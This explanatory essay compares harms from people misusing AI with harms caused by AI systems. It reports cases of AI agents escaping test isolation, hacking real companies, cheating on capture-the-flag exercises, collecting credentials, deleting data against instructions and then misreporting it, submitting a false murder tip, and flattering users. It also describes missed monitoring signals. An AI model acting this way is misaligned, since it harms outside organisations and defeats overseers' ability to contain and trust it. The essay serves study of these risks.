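Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, and by June 2026 the ACLU put the number at 15. The true number is probably higher, because defendants seldom learn that software was involved. Most of the known victims are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the software made more false matches for people of color, women, the young and the old. They treat the technology itself as a danger and note that more than 20 jurisdictions have banned its use by police. Biometric Update, a trade publication,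 puts more of the blame on lax police work. Fortune (2025) likewise blamed "our institutions". The AI Incident Database's entry on the Post's findings also lists a human as the main cause and classes the harm as unintentional, though these labels may be weak evidence.

A better matching program would produce fewer lookalikes, but it would also give officers more reason to trust those that remained, so the more promising remedies concern what officers do after a match. Under a legal settlement, Detroit's police may no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Such a rule is harder to evade than a general instruction to treat matches as leads, because it bars the specific combination that repeatedly failed. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy issued eight months after Lipps's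 arrest, requires a supervisor to review the evidence before a case reaches a prosecutor. It gives bank records as one example of what officers should look for.

Courts are starting to let people sue when police allegedly break the rule. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American police from such claims. Osorio says the detective's department already had a policy against identifying suspects this way.

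### Australia's automated debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a program known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

That works only for people with steady earnings. Someone who was out of work for the first half of the year and earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the second would truthfully report no income for 13 fortnights. The program would assume she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Staff had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers. Under the new system, the recipient had to prove she did not owe the money,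 sometimes with payslips from years before.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the responsible department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts by averaging income had no proper basis in law. That advice should have stopped the scheme, but the proposal reached ministers with an assurance that no new law was needed.

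Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of them won. Each decision applied to only one debt, and the government did not challenge these decisions in a higher court, where a defeat would have bound it in every other case. It kept issuing debts until a Federal Court case ended the practice in 2019. By then it had claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people who did not owe the money.

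Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it would not count as AI under a narrow definition. A more sophisticated program could have estimated incomes better, but it would have been run by the same officials, who continued the scheme even though they had legal advice and rulings against it.

### Invented sources in courts and police files

Language models sometimes produce references to sources that don't exist. Lawyers have been citing invented cases in court filings for several years, and courts have usually caught and fined them. The failure is more serious when an official body acts on an invented reference.

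In June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, which is common practice in American courts, and the judge signed it. The judge was supposed to check the lawyer's work, but a judge can sign a draft without looking up the cases in it. The error came to light because the wife appealed. Atherton lists a similar case in India, where a company law tribunal reportedly relied on precedents an AI system had made up.

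In another case Atherton records, police in the English West Midlands made the same kind of mistake in October 2025, when they advised that fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. Their evidence included trouble at an earlier match against West Ham, but the chief constable later admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had invented that match. A safety group led by the city council had to examine the police advice before deciding, but the group relied on the police for intelligence and was poorly placed to question it.

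A precise reference used to be decent evidence that somebody had done some work, because looking up a real case was quicker than inventing a plausible one. Overworked readers could reasonably check one reference in ten, or none. Software can now produce a precise reference without that work, but many institutions still treat references as they always did. Atherton notes that South Africa's draft national AI policy reportedly cited works that do not exist.

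### Competition between developers

In each of these cases, a specific official should have acted differently. But competition between AI developers can cause harm even when every company acts sensibly from its own point of view.

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can either release it now or spend three months testing it. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one releases early, it earns 8 and its rival earns 2. Each untested release also brings a risk of accidents that costs each company 1 on average and the public 10.

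| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 5 | 1 |
| **Company releases early** | 7 | 3 |

*What one company earns after the cost of accidents*

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had tested. The public bears an expected loss of 20, and either company can truthfully say that testing alone would have lost it customers and removed only half the danger. This is an example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure.

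Developers' own rules allow for this pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change. The clause is reasonable for one company to adopt, but if every developer had one, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all.

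Competitive pressure to neglect safety can be resisted. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers competed at the expense of safety until regulation made carelessness expensive for every firm at once. Sometimes customers and licensing authorities are enough. Uber sold its self-driving unit after the fatal crash in 2018. Cruise, another aggressive competitor, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner then gave up on robotaxis. Waymo, which was more cautious, became the market leader.

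But everybody could see whose car had hit the pedestrian. A victim of fraud usually can't tell which company's model wrote the message, or whether a model wrote it, so a careless developer may lose no customers over it. For the same reason, it is hard to show that competition caused any particular fraud or break-in. The Uber crash is still a better-documented example of competitive pressure than any published case involving language models.

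### Whether AI adds anything new

People cheated, blackmailed and wrongly arrested one another long before AI, and the FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades. Whether AI has increased the amount of these harms depends on how cost and scale have changed, and the answer differs from one harm to another.

Fraud data give the objection considerable support. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Criminals had also found a way other than AI to cut labor costs. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest category of loss in 2025 at $7.2 billion, is mostly the work of gangs in Southeast Asia who force trafficked people to run the scams.

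Victims do not consistently lose more when AI is involved. Dividing losses by complaints in the FBI's tables gives an average of about $145,000 for investment scams that mention AI, against $119,000 for investment scams in general. For romance scams, the average is lower when AI is mentioned, at $30,000 against $40,000. These averages don't measure how many people a fraudster can reach, which is where AI should matter most. The FBI did not track AI in earlier years, and nobody counts failed attempts.

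Experiments give a clearer result. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 volunteers several kinds of deceptive email. About 54 percent of recipients clicked the link when AI had researched them and written the email by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate for generic emails was 12 percent. Tailoring emails to each recipient used to require expensive human work, and a program could now do it cheaply for everyone. The groups were small, though, and a click does not necessarily lead to theft.

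AI already does much of the work in computer intrusion. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, and that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It shows that a few people can now attempt what once took a team, but it can't show how much more damage they do.

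The objection is weakest for sexual deepfakes. Skilled people could fake such pictures with editing software 20 years ago, but few did. Students now make them of their classmates, and it is hard to imagine people producing by hand as many as Grok did in 11 days. In this case AI has visibly lowered the skill needed and increased the scale, even if estimates of the number of victims are rough.

Institutions can also act on far more people than before, sometimes without any AI. Australia's welfare agency went from about 20,000 checks on possible overpayments a year to about 20,000 a week, so one bad assumption reached hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it. Face recognition changed who could become a suspect. Witnesses have always picked out the wrong person, but usually someone the police already had reason to look at. Without it, Fargo's detectives would have had no reason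 to think of a woman in Tennessee. The same searches identify people who did commit crimes, and may spare some innocent people whom police would otherwise have pursued. Nobody can say whether the software has raised or lowered the total number of wrongful arrests without a count of searches and of the wrongful arrests that follow ordinary mistakes by witnesses.

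## Harm from the behaviour of AI systems themselves

Some harm from AI comes from how people use it, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a police officer relies on a mistaken face-recognition match. AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. How worrying this is depends on whether the system failed at its task, went too far in pursuing it, or pursued something else.

### Malfunction, recklessness and goals nobody assigned

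An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, which led to Cruise losing its California permits, shows how a malfunctioning AI system can harm someone. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her as well. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but the software had misinterpreted what happened, and more accurate software would have prevented the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had left the dragging out of a report to regulators.

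*Reckless pursuit of an assigned task* is a form of misalignment in which a system is good at the work but ignores a limit or a danger that would make a conscientious person stop. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote, incorrectly, that he could not recover the data.

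The most serious form of misalignment is pursuing a goal nobody assigned. For example, an agent asked only for a report might protect another AI model from deletion. Researchers at Anthropic have observed models acting against users' instructions in this way, and some models in their earlier tests resorted to blackmail. But the researchers had designed those scenarios to see whether such behaviour would appear.

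AI systems malfunction outside the laboratory every day. Reckless agents have also harmed customers and, in the summer of 2026, companies unconnected to the agents' tasks. The developers' accounts of that summer contain no clear case of a system pursuing a goal nobody assigned, although some of OpenAI's agents came close.

### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. For these tests, developers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public version, to find out what the model could do without them. Testing a model this way is safe only if it can't reach real systems outside the exercise.

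In July 2026 OpenAI was running a very hard set of such exercises on several models, mainly a research model it never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the test computers. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises.

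OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used the software service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. Another hesitated to harm a real company until a different agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

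The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first disclosure, which was later updated, that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

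OpenAI judged the models' actions misaligned, called the incident a "warning shot", and attributed it largely to persistence. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they had read online that the test would also check whether they had found it by the intended route. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further hacking did not raise their scores.

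Most of this reckless behaviour still served the assigned test. But some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, a goal nobody had assigned. One of them wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Helping the group may still have been an indirect way of solving the exercises. The agents never formed a single coordinated force, and they often got in one another's way.

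People at OpenAI had a chance to prevent the break-in. In late May, one team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand what this meant, so they repaired the service and resumed the tests. The company had also left these tests out of the monitoring that covered much of its other work. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

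Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the analysis is not an independent check on OpenAI's account of the warnings the company missed in May.

### Tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. The company found a fourth in August. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the test machines had a working internet connection, so none of the models had to break out of anything.

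Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It had not told Claude which systems were off limits.

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs the model attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the company as real but assumed the exercise included it.

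Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet it was using must be fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The library removed the program in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

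An internal research model broke into an application belonging to a third company. It had tested whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it worked out that its target was real and stopped. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

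Meta and Google had used Irregular too. Meta said in August that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model altered the victim's internal systems. Meta would not give more details, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026).

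*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Once again, a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped when it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

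### Careless testers or misaligned models

The incidents can be blamed on human carelessness, because people told a model to hack, told it that nothing it could reach was real, and then connected it to the internet. Good exercises contain realistic targets, so a convincing website doesn't prove that a company exists. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

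McKerchar agrees in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos. He had called the OpenAI break-in more of a "containment story" than a story about an attacker, and he thinks Anthropic's cases have the same lessons. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security work. Developers should check that sealed environments are actually sealed, list the permitted targets, watch the tests while they run, and hold outside testers to the same rules.

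By September Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it concluded that its models had shown recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the beliefs Claude stated in its written reasoning.

Experiments with Mythos 5 changed the assessment most. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the original run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unmistakable proof. The researchers also showed single results from the run, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize that the results came from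 a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often in the middle of the task.

The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran the case. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often after researchers added hints that it had no authorization. Anthropic's staff sometimes disagreed about how to interpret such results, including what it means for a model to believe something.

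In nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the behaviour is harder to blame on a misconfiguration.

Google has a better case for rejecting the word "misalignment", because Gemini stopped. But Gemini, like Opus 4.7, had treated a company with the right name as a legitimate target, and Anthropic counts failing to check as a fault. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the incidents show the importance of training models "to behave responsibly", according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026).

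If misaligned behaviour is the problem, developers have to change the models as well as the test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to remove training tasks that reward cheating. They are also adding tasks that can't be completed honestly, which reward the model for stopping or asking for help. Both companies say they may need to slow the development of more capable models until this work catches up.

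The two explanations are compatible, partly because people decide how to train a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it even though its alignment scores were slightly worse. The company now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had already accepted both explanations on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It admitted to a "failure of operational security" and to models that are not "perfectly aligned", in the words quoted by TechSpot.

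Better isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, as the company says, and developers can fix a network faster than they can retrain a model. But OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, and isolation can't protect outsiders from an agent whose customers want it to use the internet. Those customers depend on the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. OpenAI found that safeguards in the form of ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and Anthropic found that the filters on a public model would have blocked its three main incidents.

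### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, from tests and its own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw, and got around restrictions on data or tools. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and rated the cases much less severe than the summer's break-ins. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

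In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, and they criticized the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

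Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not forbidden filling in forms, so a gap in the instructions contributed. But most people given the same instructions would know not to invent a witness statement about a murder, and no list of prohibitions can cover every such act. Anthropic is changing how it trains its models, and it has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

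### Chatbots, delusions and self-harm

A chatbot can do serious harm through conversation alone. Someone who believes he has uncovered a conspiracy, or who is thinking about suicide, may talk to one for hours a day, and it may agree with him.

Training partly explains the agreement. Developers adjust their models according to which answers people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. A model can therefore learn *sycophancy*, flattery or agreement regardless of the facts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had started to give weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials liked it.

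This case is on the border between misalignment and institutional failure. The model competently pursued approval in a way its developers did not want, but the developers had chosen to reward approval and had overruled their testers.

Families have made more serious allegations in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, alleged that a chatbot from Character.AI had drawn her son into an intense emotional relationship before he died by suicide. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, but the settlements don't establish whether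 the allegations were true.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures show that many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but they don't measure how many it harms, and some of these people may be better off for having something to talk to. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

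Whichever label fits, companies control several of the remedies. They can give less weight to users' ratings, test how a model behaves after hundreds of messages, and decide who may use the model. In late 2025 Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

### Little damage so far

Sceptics can point out that the test incidents did little damage. Nobody reported a physical injury, and the known losses were some data, credentials and staff time. The AI-related fraud reported to the FBI did far more damage. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the possibility that such disclosures are partly marketing, since they advertise how capable a model is. Its analysts also note that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anybody unless someone had prompted them to.

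The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth case, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The UK institute's nine runs out of 43 were about one in five, but those runs combined an open connection, a hacking task and no safeguards. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, because ordinary customers seldom ask Claude to attack anything.

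The reply is that the damage was small partly because the models were searching for a flag. They would have been just as likely to ignore warning signs if the task had led them to a hospital's records, and more capable models that behave this way could do more harm. For this reason, Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots", and it admits that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Oversight is also getting harder as models become better at recognizing tests and at solving problems without visible reasoning.

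Newer models seem less reckless. In a simulated version of its exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even if the improvement carries over to real systems, wider use could outweigh it. If people gave the newer models four times as many tasks of this kind, the number of harmful acts would rise by half.

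A newer model isn't guaranteed to behave better than its predecessor. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which makes it hard to believe that companies talk about misbehaving models only to attract customers. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

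## Which risk is greater over the next few years

People are using AI to do harm, and AI systems are also causing harm that nobody asked for. The simplest way to compare the two is to count cases.

### What the incident counts show

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton sorted them by theme. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries. Political influence operations had 25, sexual images had 12, and agents and cybersecurity had 11.

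The 64 entries (43 percent) on scams, influence operations and sexual images look like plain misuse. The other 84 are harder to sort, but their titles allow a rough reclassification.

Twelve entries cover other fake pictures, voices and videos, most of which people seem to have made deliberately. In one case, someone in Florida used a ChatGPT picture of a nonexistent homeless man to report a burglary that never happened. At least six of the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity involve an attacker, such as the X user who reportedly sent a trading bot a prompt in Morse code and got it to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Four entries in a group about chatbots concern people who reportedly consulted ChatGPT about a violent crime. But two of the entries classed as influence operations are malfunctions. In one of them, Grok reportedly called a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake.

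| Cases counted against people | Entries | Share of the 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, influence operations and sexual images | 64 | 43% |
| All apparent misuse, after reclassification | 84 | 57% |
| All apparent misuse and institutional failure | 116 | 78% |

The last row adds 32 entries about courts, police forces, employers and other institutions. Nineteen of them concern faulty documents, most of which contain invented citations or quotations. A lawyer who files a fake citation that software generated is at fault for not checking it, but the error began with the software. Counting those 19 entries against AI instead of people lowers the last figure from 78 to 66 percent.

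Most of the remaining 32 entries are malfunctions, many of them involving robotaxis and delivery robots. In the clearest example of misalignment, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, even though she told it to stop.

None of these percentages measures how common each kind of harm is. Atherton warns against reading the groups that way, because they partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. Fourteen of the 25 influence operations concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched for local reports there. The count for agents is low partly because several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff.

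The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker provides a longer series covering the whole database, with every entry labeled by a language model. The share of incidents caused mainly by humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving intentional harm. The share caused by systems that were not capable or robust enough fell. About half of all incidents are labeled as intentional, and malicious actors are the largest category, mostly because of fraud.

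Programs that generate pictures, voices and video have spread since 2022 and now account for around half of reported incidents, which fits the trend. But the number of malfunctions can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If malfunctions rose from 50 a year to 80 while frauds rose from 50 to 320, the share of malfunctions would fall from a half to a fifth.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the tracker's labels, in which two people with backgrounds in AI research and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The models had the least difficulty with the labels for cause, which is reassuring about the trend. Severity was harder even for the two people, whose agreement on it scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker is therefore more reliable on who caused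 a harm than on how severe it was.

No labelling method can correct for incidents missing from the database. A fake video of a celebrity is public from the start, but the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 became known largely because the companies disclosed them.

### What researchers have predicted

AI has a larger role in lists of possible future harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 777 risks from 43 documents, which attributed 51 percent of the risks to AI systems and 34 percent to people.

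That gap has since narrowed. The current version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It attributes 42 percent of them to AI and 38 percent to people, and the rest have an unclear cause or some other cause. Researchers therefore no longer mostly predict harm from AI itself.

Predictions naturally differ from incidents because a database of incidents contains only what has already happened, while a list of predictions can include systems that nobody has built yet. But the predictions are no better as a measure of danger, because a risk that ten documents mention can appear ten times, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. They also acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI together, which a choice between the two hides.

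### Many small losses and one large one

In a count of incidents, a stolen $10,000 and a wrecked economy are one case each. The usual correction is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, which gives the *expected loss*. A thousand frauds of $10,000 cost $10 million. An event that would cost $100 billion has the same expected loss if its probability is 0.01 percent. An incident database can't show whether that probability is 0.01 percent or zero, because it would almost certainly contain no example either way.

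American fraud figures allow a rough comparison. If AI-related losses stayed at the FBI's 2025 figure of $893 million a year, they would total about $4.5 billion over five years, so a possible $100 billion disaster would have the larger expected loss if its probability over that period were above 4.5 percent. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion a year raises that threshold to about 32 percent. These calculations leave out other countries, future growth in fraud and all non-financial harm. Still, they show that the comparison depends heavily on whether the probability of a catastrophe is a fraction of 1 percent or tens of percent.

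This kind of reasoning can go wrong when the possible loss is extinction. In the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero outweighs every other problem. Their objection is right for infinite losses, but a loss of $100 billion or a million lives is finite, so its probability matters.

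### What 272 experts expected

In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated such probabilities. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk.

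Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. An expert might put 60 points on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. The published probabilities are the average points experts gave to that level.

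The experts did this for two scenarios covering the following five years. Under *business as usual*, companies and governments carry on as they are and add no measures aimed specifically at AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept these descriptions short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

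| Risk | Catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

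*The misalignment figure follows from a stated fall of 8 points to 9 percent.*

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5 percent probability.

The survey can't establish whether misuse or misalignment is more likely. Misuse seems slightly ahead, at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks against 17 percent for misalignment, but the interval for weapons and cyberattacks begins at 15.1 percent. The top category, dangerous capabilities, covers both risks, so it doesn't help separate them.

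The risks on each side can't be added up either, because they overlap. If rival companies rushed out an unsafe model and a terrorist used it to attack a power grid, the disaster would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, 18 of them at 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, since catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined probability.

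The choice of experts may also have raised the figures, because specialists rated their own subjects, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. Only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Other respondents volunteered through a public form.

In one question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, which avoided the problem of specialists rating their own subjects. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), power centralization (23.5 percent), and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Misalignment was not in the top five. On this measure, people more clearly pose the greater risk, although the question measured concern, not probability.

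The answers also predate the summer of 2026. One expert wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another thought that by 2030 models might complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Since then, some of OpenAI's agents have collected credentials for the group instead of doing their assigned exercises, so a panel answering today might well rate the risk of misalignment higher.

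Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make accurate predictions, have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. But those estimates were for roughly 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required only one million, or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year.

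The stricter threshold explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In earlier studies, specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did. Superforecasters may be better calibrated in general, but neither group has a record of predicting catastrophes from AI, because there haven't been any.

### A rogue human before a rogue AI

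Some people argue that harm from misuse must come before harm from rogue AI, whatever the exact probabilities. In the best-known version, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the same day as the one-sentence extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that any harm people fear from a rogue AI will be "far more likely at a much earlier stage" to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help.

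They don't spell out the reason, but presumably a person can make up for what a system lacks. An AI system acting alone would have to plan a biological attack, obtain the materials and avoid detection, whereas a human attacker may need help with only one of those steps. A weaker system could provide that help, and developers build weaker systems first. This is the most convincing part of the argument.

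The argument also requires people who are willing to do the harm. Many people are willing to commit fraud or extortion, but almost nobody wants to kill everyone, and a person who wants money or power needs other people to be alive. The argument is therefore weaker for extinction than for theft. Lazar and colleagues also include people who use AI negligently or recklessly. This makes the premise easier to accept but the conclusion less clear, because a disaster caused by a careless company releasing a misaligned system would involve both a rogue human and a rogue AI.

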